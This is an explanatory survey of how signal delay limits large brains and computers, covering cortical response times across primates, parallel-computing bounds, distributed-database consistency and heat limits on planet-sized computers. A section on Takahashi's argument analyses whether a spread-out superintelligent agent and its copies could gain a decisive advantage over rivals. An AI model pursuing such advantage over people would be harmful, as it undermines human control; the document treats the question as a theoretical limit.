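Rhythms are an indirect measure of speed. *Cerebral cortical processing time is elongated in human brain evolution* (Itoh, Konoike and colleagues, 2022) timed the brain's response to sounds in 18 people, one chimpanzee, seven rhesus macaques and four marmosets (small monkeys). Scalp electrodes recorded a positive peak called P1, from an early stage of processing in the cortex, then a negative peak called N1, which marks the detection of a new sound.

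| Species | Brain mass | Cortical neurons | P1 | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmoset | 8 g | 0.24 billion | 14 ms | 43 ms |
| Rhesus macaque | 89 g | 1.7 billion | 26 ms | 51 ms |
| Chimpanzee | 376 g | 4.9 billion (estimate) | 36 ms | 59 ms |
| Human | 1,250 g | 16.3 billion | 53 ms | 104 ms |

The larger brains were slower at both stages. Little of this delay arises on the way from the ear, since the first neurons in the auditory cortex respond within 10 to 20 milliseconds in people, macaques and marmosets. Itoh and colleagues tested two explanations: if distance is the cause, the times should rise with the radius of the brain, and if each neuron adds its own processing time, they should rise with the number of neurons. For N1, neuron number explained 99.6 percent of the variation and radius 87.7 percent. The measurements fit a rise of about 4 milliseconds for each extra billion neurons.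 For P1, radius did better at first, but when the researchers matched the peaks between species more carefully, the two did almost equally well.

Data from four species, one of them represented by a single chimpanzee, cannot firmly separate the effects of brain radius and number of neurons, which grow together. Still, distance does not easily explain the jump from chimpanzee to human, in which the radius grows by half, the number of neurons more than triples, and N1 comes 76 percent later. A large mind can evidently be slower because it does more processing before it reaches a result, rather than because it waits longer for signals. Itoh and colleagues think the longer processing may have helped people to analyze speech.

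A 2022 simulation study, *Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics*, points the same way. It compared models of human and chimpanzee brain wiring on a simple decision task. The human network was more accurate than the chimpanzee network when it had a long time to decide, but less accurate when it had a short time. The paper attributes this to greater inhibition in the human brain and less variety in how its regions respond, and does not invoke conduction delay.

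Evolution has reduced delay far less in the rest of the body. According to *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a commentary on nerve speeds in animals, signals average 70 m/s in an elephant's nerves and 42 m/s in a shrew's, but the elephant's limb is 100 times as long. The commentary puts the elephant's delay at 50 times the shrew's, although these figures give 60. One remedy is to leave quick reactions to circuits near the muscles. The spinal cords of mice, rats and turtles contain circuits that can produce short rhythmic movements on their own. The Scientist's *How is information transmitted in large animals* quotes a researcher who suspects that very large animals use such circuits to overcome the lag. Nobody has identified them in whales, because samples are lacking.

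### Specialized hemispheres

Ringo and colleagues proposed that delay has a similar effect inside the brain. They calculated that an average myelinated axon between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the human brain, takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. A single crossing might do little harm, but many computations pass signals back and forth until the network settles on an answer. Ten crossings would take a quarter of a second. Thick axons are faster, but there are too few of them to carry all the detail that such tasks need. Ringo and colleagues therefore expected each detailed, urgent task to become concentrated in one hemisphere. Tasks that share neurons would end up in the same hemisphere, and over time the two hemispheres would specialize.

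*Corpus Callosum Size* describes brain scans of 11 species of monkeys and apes, including people. In species with larger brains, the corpus callosum is smaller relative to the cortex it connects, and people have the smallest callosum of any primate for the size of their brains. This is consistent with conduction delay making the hemispheres work more independently, but a shortage of space for axons would produce the same result even if signals were instantaneous.

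Tests of specialization itself have been less favorable. Chauvel, Uszynski and colleagues (2025) report in *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* that a large comparison across mammals found only partial support for the link between brain size, delay and asymmetry. In their own scans of 49 chimpanzees, animals with no clear hand preference had higher values, in the front and middle of the callosum, on a measure of how strongly its fibers guide the movement of water. This tentatively supports the link, since it suggests that chimpanzees with less specialized hands may have better-organized connections between hemispheres. However, the measure is a poor guide to conduction time, and a comparison within one species can't show the effect of a larger brain.

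### Two reasons for modules

Larger brains are more modular in general, and specialized hemispheres are one example. The long pathways that Liewald and colleagues studied contain only about 2 percent of the white-matter axons that connect regions within a human hemisphere. Most of the others link neighboring regions. Kaas (2000), in *Why is brain size so important*, gives two reasons for such an arrangement. Long axons make it hard to keep conduction times short, and as the number of neurons grows, it is hard for each one to stay connected to the same share of the others.

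The second reason is the number of connections each neuron would need, which is unrelated to speed. A human cortex has 67 times as many neurons as a marmoset's, so a human neuron would need 67 times as many connections to reach the same fraction of them. *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter* (Wen and Chklovskii, 2005) uses a theory in which brains minimize conduction delay to derive a much slower increase, with connections per neuron growing as the square root of the number of neurons. By that rule, each neuron in a cortex with 100 times as many neurons has ten times as many connections, and so reaches a tenth of the fraction it did before. But the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg had already proposed the same rule from a simple division of the cortex into as many compartments as there are neurons in each. We therefore can't determine from the observed pattern which pressure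 produced it.

The thickness of axons is better evidence that timing matters. If brains only had to save space and energy, they would have no reason to use thick axons. *Network causality, axonal computations, and Poffenberger*, a 2017 review, reports that thick axons are most common in the callosal pathways between motor, touch and visual areas, while thinner ones serve the prefrontal, parietal and temporal areas involved in planning, language and memory. Brains use thick, fast axons where the body has to react quickly, and much of what people call thinking runs on slower ones. Liewald and colleagues suggest that slow axons are useful too. A neuron that receives signals over paths with different delays can respond to a pattern spread out in time, such as the sounds that distinguish *b* from *p*.

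Elephants could help show whether distance or the number of neurons drives the hemispheres to specialize. An African elephant's brain is about three times the size of a human's but has fewer cortical neurons, as Itoh and colleagues note. An elephant's hemispheres should therefore differ from each other at least as much as a person's if distance is the cause, but less if the number of neurons is. Ringo and colleagues predicted in 1994 that elephants, whales and dolphins would show strong specialization, but no one seems to have tested this directly.

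## How distance limits parallel computation

Some limits apply to any machine whose parts take up space and exchange signals at a finite speed, even if it avoids the compromises that slow signals and the size of the skull force on brains. Computer scientists worked out several of these limits in the 1980s and 1990s, when computers with many thousands of processors were new.

### How much work can affect one answer

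Suppose that a machine has to deliver an answer at one place within a time *T*. An operation at a distance *x* from that place can affect the answer only if it finishes at least *x*/*c* before the deadline, where *c* is the speed of light. The places and times that meet this condition form the answer's past light cone. When a time *s* remains, the hardware that can still contribute lies within a sphere of radius *cs*, which has a volume of (4/3)π*c*<sup>3</sup>*s*<sup>3</sup>. If each cubic meter of hardware performs *r* operations a second, adding up the contributions from *s* = *T* down to zero gives the greatest number of operations that can bear on the answer:

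*W* = (π/3) *r* *c*<sup>3</sup> *T*<sup>4</sup>

Halving the available time therefore cuts the maximum work to a sixteenth, and hardware outside the cone cannot contribute to the answer. If the question also starts where the answer is due, signals must travel out and back, which lowers the maximum to *W*/8.

*Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium* (Karp, Jansson and colleagues, 2024) lists the supercomputer Frontier at 1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second on 370 square meters of floor. If its cabinets are about two meters high, that is roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per cubic meter. Hardware of that density could contribute at most 2.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations to an answer due in a microsecond, and it would have to fill a sphere 600 meters across to do so. Frontier itself takes about 25 milliseconds to perform that many operations.

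The amount of work a machine can do grows with the fourth power of the deadline only while the machine is larger than the region light can cover in that time. Light crosses a data center 300 meters wide in one microsecond. If an answer is due in a second, almost all the hardware can contribute for almost the whole second, and halving the deadline only halves the work the machine can do.

### Why textbook algorithms lose their speed

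Theorists often judge a parallel algorithm by its longest chain of dependent steps and ignore the time spent sending messages. For example, a machine with one number in each of its *N* processing units can add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains, which takes about log<sub>2</sub> *N* stages. A million numbers take about 20 stages and a billion take about 30, so adding a thousand times as many numbers takes only 50% more time.

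*N* units of equal size fill a volume whose width grows as *N*<sup>1/3</sup>. A billion-unit machine is therefore ten times as wide as a million-unit one, and signals take ten times as long to cross it. If each unit is a one-centimeter cube and each addition takes a nanosecond, the smaller machine needs 20 nanoseconds for arithmetic and about 3 for light to cross it. The larger one needs 30 for arithmetic and 33 for the crossing. Beyond that size, the crossing takes most of the time. Data centers spread their chips over floors, partly to get rid of heat, and the width of a flat machine grows faster, as *N*<sup>1/2</sup>.

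Vitányi (1986), in *Nonsequential Computation and Laws of Nature*, used the same geometry against a proposal from a book on chip design. The book described a tree of processors that could solve the traveling salesman problem, which asks for a short route through a set of cities, by testing every candidate route at once. The processor at the root sends out the problem, each processor at the far end tests one route, and the results pass back up. A tree with *n* levels can test 2<sup>*n*</sup> routes in a number of stages proportional to *n*, but the machine's width grows as 2<sup>*n*/3</sup>. If each processor fills one cubic micrometer, light takes 22 microseconds to get from the center of a 100-level machine to its edge, almost three days with 200 levels, and about 83 million years with 300 levels.

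Clever wiring doesn't help much. In the 1980s many designers favored the hypercube, a network in which a message needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *N* hops to get from any of *N* processors to any other. The Connection Machine, an early parallel computer, linked its 65,536 processors this way. Vitányi (1987), in *Locality, Communication, and Interconnect Length in Multicomputers*, proved that the average wire in a hypercube must be at least 7*R*/(16 log<sub>2</sub> *N*) long, where *R* is the radius of a sphere just large enough to hold the processors. This minimum is 1.4 times the width of a processor for a million processors, and 9.3 times for a billion. Each hop therefore gets longer as the machine grows, even though the number of hops hardly rises.

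The proof assumes that wires have no thickness and can pass through anything, so real machines do worse. Vitányi accounted for the volume of the wires, which push the processors apart, and estimated that the volume of a hypercube grows at least as fast as *N*<sup>3/2</sup>. A thousand times as many processors would then make the machine about 32 times as wide, instead of ten times. White matter similarly pushes neurons apart in large brains.

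### Fisher's limit on running time

The light-cone count also works in reverse. If the work that can affect an answer grows at most as *T*<sup>4</sup>, an answer that depends on *W* operations needs a time at least proportional to *W*<sup>1/4</sup>. The mathematician David Fisher proved a general version of this in *Your favorite parallel algorithms might not be as fast as you think* (1988). Fisher assumed a machine in *d* dimensions, with a finite density of processors and a finite signal speed. A problem with *I* inputs, *K* outputs and *W* operations then takes a time at least proportional to the largest of

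*I*<sup>1/*d*</sup>, *K*<sup>1/*d*</sup> and *W*<sup>1/(*d*+1)</sup>

The first two terms reflect the space that inputs and outputs take up.

Fisher's example was the standard method for multiplying two matrices, or tables of numbers. Matrix multiplication is also the main operation in neural networks. For tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the method has about *n*<sup>2</sup> inputs and outputs and *n*<sup>3</sup> multiplications. If messages took no time and processors were unlimited, it would take about log<sub>2</sub> *n* stages. Fisher's formula gives a minimum time proportional to *n*<sup>3/4</sup> in a three-dimensional machine and *n* in a flat one. When *n* is 10,000, the method would take about 14 stages without signal delay, while the minimum times with delay are 1,000 and 10,000 signal steps between adjacent processors, up to a constant factor.

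*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) reviews the physical limits on computing and finds most of them too loose to matter in practice, but Fisher's reasonably tight. Under Fisher's limit, a third dimension helps little. Parallel hardware can reduce a job's sequential step count to its cube root at best on a flat machine and its fourth root in a solid one, so a job that takes *t* steps on flat chips takes at best about *t*<sup>3/4</sup> in a stack of them. A million steps would become about 32,000, and only if engineers could keep adding layers without limit.

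Denser hardware brings equally modest gains. Karp and colleagues modeled a computer as a continuous sheet of processing power in which messages travel at the speed of light. They compared a sheet as dense as an Nvidia A100, an accelerator chip, with one a billion times denser. At the largest useful size, the denser sheet ran conventional scientific algorithms little more than 1,000 times faster. That agrees with Fisher's bound, since 1,000 is the cube root of a billion. Only matrix multiplication kept improving on larger problems. The model's assumptions favor it, however, because every part of the sheet can read from a shared outside memory with no travel time.

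Prada and Mali (2025), in *Realizable Circuit Complexity*, derive a stricter bound from the fact that data must enter a region through its surface. If a computation in three dimensions needs all *n* bits of its input at once, its time must grow at least as fast as *n*<sup>1/2</sup>, rather than Fisher's *n*<sup>1/3</sup>. Only Fisher's weaker bound applies to a machine that loads its data gradually or already stores it throughout its volume. Prada and Mali also find that the running time of attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another, must grow at least as fast as the cube root of the information that must cross between parts of the machine. Splitting attention among more parallel units reduces the time by a constant factor but does not remove the cube-root bound.

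### Machines that can keep growing

In *Horizons of Parallel Computation* (1995), Bilardi and Preparata assumed that signal speed and device size had already reached their physical limits, and asked which designs could still grow. They proposed a grid of modules in which each module is limited in size, works in step internally, and connects only to its neighbors. Vitányi had also suggested grids as the eventual solution, since their wires need not lengthen as the machine grows.

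This supports the view that a very large mind would have modular hardware. Its thinking need not be modular too, because a program on a grid can still combine information from every module if it waits for the information to pass from neighbor to neighbor.

Engineers often hide delays by giving a processor other work while it waits. Bilardi and Preparata concluded that this method must fail as machines grow. A processor that waits 1,000 steps for a reply needs 1,000 steps of independent work, and in a machine ten times as wide it needs ten times as much. Eventually the program runs out of independent tasks, or the processor runs out of nearby memory to hold them.

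Because signals take time to travel, *N* processors can be more than *N* times as fast as one. A lone processor needs all of the data, and much of it has to be far away. If 1,000 processors divide the data among them, each share fills a thousandth of the volume and is a tenth as wide, so fetching from it is quicker. A standard argument, which Markov sets out, limits the speedup to *N* because one processor can do the jobs of all *N* in turn, but it leaves out this difference in distance. In *Processor-Time Tradeoffs under Bounded-Speed Message Propagation* (1995), Bilardi and Preparata showed that the speedup can exceed the number of processors, and that better scheduling on a machine with fewer processors cannot remove the advantage. A large machine therefore gains most from its size when each part works mainly on data stored close by.

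### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

These results describe how delay grows with size, but not how fast the parts can be. Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the physical limits of a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one liter. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum energy for an operation of a given speed. If the computer could use all the energy in its mass, it could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. This total is the same whether the energy is divided among a few fast parts or many slow ones.

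Lloyd's computer would also hold about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits, and each could change more than 10<sup>19</sup> times a second. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross its 10 centimeters, and in that time each bit could change about ten billion times. The computer would therefore be highly parallel, because each part would have to do a huge amount of work before it could receive anything from the other side. The ratio of crossing time to step time is about ten billion for Lloyd's computer, while Sandberg put it at 0.1 to 10 for the brain.

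No known technology could build such a machine, because its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd's more modest version uses ordinary matter, stores one bit on each atom, and performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per bit each second. In the same liter, each part would still perform about 300,000 operations in the time a signal took to cross the machine.

Compressing the computer reduces its memory and makes it more serial, meaning that it takes fewer steps in the time a signal takes to cross it. In Lloyd's formulas for hot matter, the number of steps per crossing falls only with the fourth root of the width, so a computer one sixteenth as wide takes half as many steps per crossing and has an eighth of the memory. The limit of compression is a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> meters, which would hold about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. A signal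 could travel around it in roughly the time a bit takes to change. Every bit could then affect every other within about one operation, so the delay between parts would hardly matter. Whether anyone could program a black hole or read out the result depends on unsettled physics. Lloyd estimates that this one would evaporate in about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds.

A later reply, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that the limits for a one-kilogram computer are lower, at 10<sup>47</sup> operations a second if it is parallel and 10<sup>42</sup> if it is serial. On these figures, the serial limit is 100,000 times lower than the parallel one, whereas Lloyd's limit is the same for both.

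### Which tasks lose most

A machine with 1,000 times the volume is ten times as wide. The effect of this added distance on a computation depends on how its parts rely on one another.

| Kind of task | Example | Effect of the extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | Testing many possible passwords | One longer trip out and back |
| Neighbor-to-neighbor problems | Simulating the weather | None on each step |
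| Problems that combine everything | Adding up a total | Up to ten times the delay for each combination |
| Long dependent chains through scattered data | Following a trail of references, each found in the last | Up to ten times the delay for every step |

Distance barely slows independent searches until the signal's trip takes longer than the search, as it does in the tree that tests every route. Neighbor problems also tolerate distance well, because most of the work stays inside each processor's region. A block of 100 × 100 × 100 cells contains a million cells, but only about 60,000 of them lie on its faces, where it has to exchange results with other blocks. According to lecture notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks, *Parallel Algorithm Design & Performance Analysis*, programmers can usually get good performance from large problems of this kind, whereas the network often limits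 programs with collective communication. Some neighbor problems do slow down, because a wider grid needs more steps when a change at one edge has to affect the other before the answer is complete.

Karp and colleagues studied two methods that combine data from the whole machine. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, makes every output depend on every input. The conjugate gradient method, which solves large sets of equations, needs totals from all processors in every round. Signal delay limited both methods much sooner than it limited matrix multiplication. In some cases the modeled computation finished earliest when it used only part of the machine, because more hardware would have added more signal travel time than it saved in computing time.

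In existing supercomputers, most of the delay still comes from switches and other equipment, and only a small part comes from distance. If Frontier's floor space were a square, it would be about 19 meters wide, and light would cross it in 64 nanoseconds. Karp and colleagues put the latency of a modern supercomputer network at about a microsecond, or roughly 16 times as long.

Long chains of dependent steps are difficult to speed up even when signal delay is negligible. *A Note on Parallel Algorithmic Speedup Bounds* (2011) gives two lower limits on running time. One is the total work divided by the number of processors. The other is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Adding processors reduces only the first. Amdahl's law expresses the second limit as the fraction of a program's running time that is unavoidably serial. If that fraction is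 5 percent, no number of processors can make the program more than 20 times faster.

For some problems, nobody has found a way to shorten the chain of dependent steps much. One example is the circuit value problem, which asks for the output of a given logic circuit. According to *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (2026), no known parallel method for this problem achieves a speedup that grows as even a small power of the problem's size. Theorists suspect, but have not proved, that no method with a drastically shorter chain exists.

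Distance need not slow a long chain of steps, because the chain can run on one processor with its data close by. Running it in a larger machine then makes it neither faster nor slower. Distance does slow the chain when the data are too large to keep nearby. A million steps of one nanosecond each take a millisecond. If every step must also fetch data from 100 meters away, the same chain takes about two thirds of a second.

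Even then, a larger machine can do more in total. If the problem grows with the machine, as John Gustafson proposed in 1988, the serial part matters much less. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) gives this scaled speedup as *s* + *pP*, where *s* is the serial fraction, *p* the parallel fraction and *P* the number of processors. With 5 percent serial work and 1,000 processors, the speedup is about 950, compared with less than 20 for a problem of fixed size. Markov objects that the formula ignores the growing distance between processors, and that Fisher's bound rules out such proportional gains in general. The formula remains a good approximation for work that divides into nearly independent pieces, such as Web searches.

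The clearest case is computing separate answers. A machine ten times as wide has room for 1,000 times as many chains of computation, each in its own small region and running at the same speed as before. If the chains don't have to keep shared data consistent, the machine produces 1,000 times as many answers in the same time, but each answer takes just as long.

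## What it costs distant parts to agree on shared information

People usually expect a single agent to have one set of beliefs and one plan. If the agent keeps copies of these in different places, signal delay can cause the copies to differ. Databases with copies in several cities have the same problem, and computer scientists have proved the minimum time such copies need to agree.

Suppose an agent runs in two data centers 6,000 kilometers apart, and a message between them takes 30 milliseconds through optical fiber. Each center stores a copy of the destination of the agent's only repair ship. At the same moment, the western center changes the destination to Boston and the eastern center changes it to Lisbon. If both send orders immediately, the captain gets conflicting instructions, and neither center can detect the conflict for 30 milliseconds. A rule that favors the eastern center in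 a tie would determine which order stands, but it would not prevent both from being sent.

To avoid this, at least one center has to wait. If only the eastern center may change the record, the western center needs a 60-millisecond round trip to get a change made. If the two centers have perfectly synchronized clocks, each can send its change to the other and wait only 30 milliseconds before acting on it. By then, any change the other center made at the same moment has arrived, so both can apply the same rule for ties and send the same order.

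### The shortest possible wait

No method can get below 30 milliseconds here without making reads slower. The result goes back to *PRAM* (Sandberg and Lipton, 1988), which proposed a shared memory that gains speed by letting its copies become inconsistent. (This is Jonathan Sandberg, not the Anders Sandberg who wrote about Jupiter brains.) *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability* (Attiya and Welch, 1994) made the proof precise.

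The theorem applies to a shared memory that is sequentially consistent. This means that all the reads and writes at every site could fit into a single list, with each site's own actions in their original order, so that every read returns the latest value written before it in the list. If a read takes at most *r*, a write takes at most *w*, and a message takes *d*, then

*r* + *w* ≥ *d*

The proof uses two records, *X* and *Y*, which both start at 0. The western site sets *X* to 1 and then reads *Y*, while the eastern site sets *Y* to 1 and then reads *X*. If a write and a read together take less than *d*, both sites finish before any message arrives, so both read 0. No single list can contain these results. Because the western site read 0, its read must come before the eastern site's write, and therefore before the eastern site's read. Because the eastern site also read 0, its read must come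 before the western site's write, and therefore before the western site's read. Each read would have to come before the other.

The bound holds even with perfect clocks, no failures and instant local processing, so real systems can only do worse. *Proving PACELC* (Golab, 2018) proves a similar bound for a single record when a read and a write overlap in time. Golab also notes that databases such as Amazon's Dynamo wait for acknowledgments instead of relying on clocks, which makes their delays at least twice the minimum.

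Designers can choose which operation has to wait. In one of Attiya and Welch's methods, reads are instant and writes take the full delay, and another method does the reverse. An agent that consults its beliefs much more often than it revises them would lose little time with the first method.

Linearizability is stricter because the list must also match real time. If one action ends before another begins, anywhere in the system, it must come first in the list. Attiya and Welch found that this requirement adds no delay when clocks are perfect. When clocks are imperfect and message delays vary by up to *u*, a linearizable read takes at least *u*/4 in the worst case and a write at least *u*/2, while a sequentially consistent memory can still make either reads or writes instant.

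The proof shifts all the events at one site, along with its clock, slightly earlier or later, which the sites themselves cannot detect. An agent with a sequentially consistent memory could therefore seem unified to its own parts even when an outside observer could see that one part had acted on an old value. The parts could detect this only if they also learned of each other's actions through the outside world, for example by watching the ship turn.

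*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) shows which guarantees force a site to wait for the network, assuming unsynchronized clocks and no upper limit on message delay.

| Guarantee | What the sites can rely on | Writes wait | Reads wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | One order of events, which matches real time | Yes | Yes |
| Sequential consistency | One order of events, which some sites may see late | Yes | No |
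| Causal consistency | Causes appear before their effects, but unrelated changes may appear in different orders | No | No |

Causal consistency is the only one of the three that lets each center complete every operation without waiting for the other, but it would also let the two centers send the ship to different ports.

### Broken links and slow links

The best-known theorem in this area, CAP, is about broken links. Eric Brewer, a computer scientist, conjectured it in 2000, and Gilbert and Lynch proved it in 2002 in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. When a network can lose messages, no shared record can be both consistent, in the linearizable sense, and available, meaning that every working site eventually answers every request. Suppose the link between two groups of computers fails, one group changes a record, and someone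 then asks the other group for the record's value. The second group has to give the old value or not answer.

An agent whose parts lose contact faces the same choice. One part can stop acting on shared matters until the link returns, or both can carry on and risk a conflict. Gilbert and Lynch also showed that the conflict need not last. If clocks run at the same rate and messages that aren't lost arrive within a known time, a system can return current values while the link works, return old ones while the link is down, and catch up within a fixed time after the link recovers.

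Gilbert and Lynch's definition of availability sets no deadline for a response, so the CAP theorem doesn't limit how fast a system can respond. Golab connects the theorem to results that do limit response time by arguing that if consistent operations must take longer as messages take longer, they never finish when messages never arrive. *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem* (2021) likewise treats a broken link as one with infinite latency, and derives a numerical relation between inconsistency, unavailability and latency.

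In 2012, the computer scientist Daniel Abadi argued that many databases give up consistency even when every link works, because their designers want faster answers. Golab's paper formalizes his argument. This tradeoff matters more for a large mind, since distance slows every message while failures may be rare.

### Measured times in a global database

Spanner, Google's worldwide database, divides its records into groups and keeps several copies of each group, usually in different data centers. According to Google Cloud, a majority of the voting copies must take part in every change. *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) reports the database's speed over 24 hours in Google's advertising system, which kept three copies of its data on the US east coast and two on the west coast.

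| Operation | Average time | Number in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Read | 8.7 ms | 21.5 billion |
| Change within one group of records | 72.3 ms | 31.2 million |
| Change across several groups | 103.0 ms | 32.1 million |

Changes took roughly ten times as long as reads, but there were about 340 reads for every change, so the average operation took only about 8.9 milliseconds.

Distance probably explains only part of the 72 milliseconds. The measurements came from servers on the east coast, where three of the five copies could form a majority without the west. Some changes took much longer because they had to wait for other changes to the same records. In a separate test with all the copies less than a millisecond apart, a change still took about 14 milliseconds, of which about 5 were a deliberate wait. Spanner's clocks can disagree by a few milliseconds despite GPS receivers and atomic clocks,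 so to stay linearizable it holds back each change until its timestamp has passed on every clock.

Delays are longer when users are far from the copy that leads the voting. *Quantifying Google Cloud Spanner's Geographic Latency* (2020) describes tests of Spanner that the retailer Wayfair ran from several cities. In the worst case, with the user in Frankfurt and the leading copy in Iowa, operations took up to 15 times as long as in Wayfair's existing database. Reads that accepted data 15 seconds old avoided most of the delay, because a nearby copy could answer them.

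*Cloud Spanner Region Configuration for Topology Service* (a_richter, 2025), from the software company GitLab, reports that requests to a service in the United States took 12 milliseconds from the eastern US, 106 from Europe and 184 from Asia. GitLab decided to keep its main voting copies close together in the eastern US, where they could agree quickly, and to put read-only copies on other continents. This arrangement resembles den Otter's Jupiter brain, which has a compact "essential self".

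### Takahashi's argument about a spread-out agent

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, first published in Japanese in 2018), Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, asks whether one superintelligent agent could gain a decisive advantage, meaning an effective answer to every move its rivals could make. One obstacle is that an agent spread over a greater distance responds more slowly. The agent could station copies of itself in distant places to respond locally, but Takahashi argues that the copies would still have to share information and agree on decisions.

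Takahashi bases this on CAP and on FLP, a 1985 theorem by Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson. FLP shows that if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer in a group may crash, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the group reaches agreement in a finite time. This is because the other computers can't distinguish a crashed computer from a slow one. Takahashi concludes that distributed systems have a maximum guaranteed response speed. Together with the speed of light, this would limit the computing power that an agent and its copies can use within a given response time, so making more copies could not increase its advantage indefinitely.

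The bound *r* + *w* ≥ *d* supports this conclusion better than the CAP and FLP theorems do, because it holds even when nothing fails. CAP and FLP don't establish the conclusion, since neither involves distance or signal speed. Both describe what can go wrong when messages get lost or computers crash, and Takahashi concedes that systems can often avoid these difficulties by waiting for failures to clear. The light-cone count from parallel computing also limits how much hardware can contribute to an answer by a deadline.

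Even with these replacements, the conclusion applies only to decisions the copies must share. A copy that already has a goal and the authority to act can respond at local speed. It is at a disadvantage only in very short contests, which a rival with more hardware nearby may win.

Takahashi also expects slow responses to severely limit any mind that emerged from a computer network. The farthest points on Earth are about 20,000 kilometers apart, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 200 milliseconds, roughly a human reaction time. This delay would put such a mind at a serious disadvantage to a compact machine, but hardly at a disadvantage to human organizations.

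### Ways to wait less

The bounds apply only when several sites can change the same information and all must see the changes in the same order. An agent can arrange its work so that less of its information meets both conditions.

Some updates give the same result in any order. If two sites count passing ships, each can add its own sightings immediately and send them to the other later. Wikipedia's *CAP theorem* credits Kenneth Birman and Roy Friedman with a 1996 result showing that the lower bound applies only to operations whose order matters. Much evidence can also be combined in any order, because under Bayes' rule each independent observation adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds for a hypothesis. Two sites that exchange all their observations therefore reach the same belief. They remain one agent, although at any moment each may lack the other's latest evidence.

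Plans are harder to combine than evidence. Attiya and Welch found that a site can add a task to a shared queue instantly, but removing the next task can require at least the full message delay. If removing a task were always faster than that, two sites could take the same one.

Local authority avoids many of these conflicts. If the eastern center alone controls the repair ship and the western center alone controls a power station, each can act without waiting for the other. Spanner lets its users keep each customer's records near that customer, and can move the records if the customer's activity moves elsewhere. The centers can also divide a shared budget in advance. If each gets 50 of 100 units, together they can't exceed the total, and they need to communicate only when one runs short.

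A system that leaves some decisions to local sites is still one agent if those sites follow a common plan and accept changes to it. If each site can also revise its own goals, the system will eventually become several agents. Designs for star-sized minds often rely on layers of local authority.

A system can also make global decisions less often. Brooker (2024), an engineer at Amazon, describes a database called Aurora DSQL that contacts distant regions only at the end of each transaction, which is a group of reads and changes that must succeed or fail together. If the delay is 20 milliseconds, a transaction with ten statements waits 20 milliseconds in total, instead of 200 if every statement had to wait. This optimistic method does the work first and checks for conflicts at the end, and a transaction that conflicts with another must start again. It therefore works best when the sites seldom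 change the same records.

Spanner schedules some global changes in advance. A change to a database's structure can affect millions of groups of records, so Spanner sets a future time for it, and the servers keep using the old structure until then. An agent could change its plan in the same way. On Earth it would need to give its parts only about a tenth of a second's notice, plus time for processing, and none of them would have to stop work. It would remain a single agent, but only if its parts didn't diverge too much between global decisions.

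Identical copies of a program can sometimes agree without exchanging messages about the decision. If they start in the same state and receive the same data in the same order, they reach the same decision. Corbett and colleagues mention a database called Calvin that fixes the order of its transactions before executing them in that order.

The data still has to reach both copies. If a sensor near the western center detects a storm, the eastern copy can't know this for 30 milliseconds. The copies can stay identical if the western copy also ignores the storm until then, but this brings back the delay. They can instead agree in advance that, for example, the western copy will recall the ship if it detects a storm. The eastern copy then knows what the western copy would do in a storm, but it still can't know for 30 milliseconds whether there is one.

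The computation must also be exactly repeatable. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two machines that divide the arithmetic differently may therefore pick different options when two are nearly equal.

As long as the copies use only shared data and follow the same program exactly, they act as one agent in two places, whether or not they share one experience. If each starts making decisions from private memories, they become two agents with a common origin. They can later exchange observations and merge their beliefs, but if each has promised the same ship to a different port, one of them will have to break its promise.

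## Computers the size of planets and solar systems

Heat limits how tightly builders can pack the parts of a large machine to shorten the time signals take to travel between them. Nearly all the power that goes into a computer comes out as heat, and in space the heat can leave only as radiation from a surface. A machine ten times as wide has 1,000 times the volume producing heat but only 100 times the surface radiating it. Its builders must run the parts more slowly, give up much of the volume to cooling, or spread the parts out.

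Technical discussion of this problem goes back to Anders Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), a paper on Jupiter brains. His later post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a simple version of the calculation.

### The largest sphere that can cool itself

Suppose that a sphere of radius *R* produces *P* watts of heat in every cubic meter, for a total of (4/3)π*R*<sup>3</sup>*P*. A surface at temperature *T* radiates at most σ*T*<sup>4</sup> watts per square meter, where σ is a constant of nature equal to 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>. The whole surface therefore sheds 4π*R*<sup>2</sup>σ*T*<sup>4</sup>. The temperature holds steady when the two amounts are equal, which gives

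*R* = 3σ*T*<sup>4</sup>/*P*

Any larger sphere would get hotter than *T*. Sandberg sets *T* at 3,600 K, on the grounds that molecular matter melts above that, and assumes that heat reaches the surface easily. The table also lists the same limits at room temperature.

| Hardware | Heat per cubic meter | Greatest radius at 3,600 K | Greatest radius at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dense in power as a processor chip | 100 million W | 29 cm | 0.014 mm |
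| Quantum-dot logic | 62,000 W | 470 m | 2 cm |
| As dense in power as a human brain | 14,300 W | 2 km | 10 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic at 3% speed | 62 W | 470 km | 22 m |

(Quantum-dot logic is a proposed type of circuit whose elements each confine a few electrons.)

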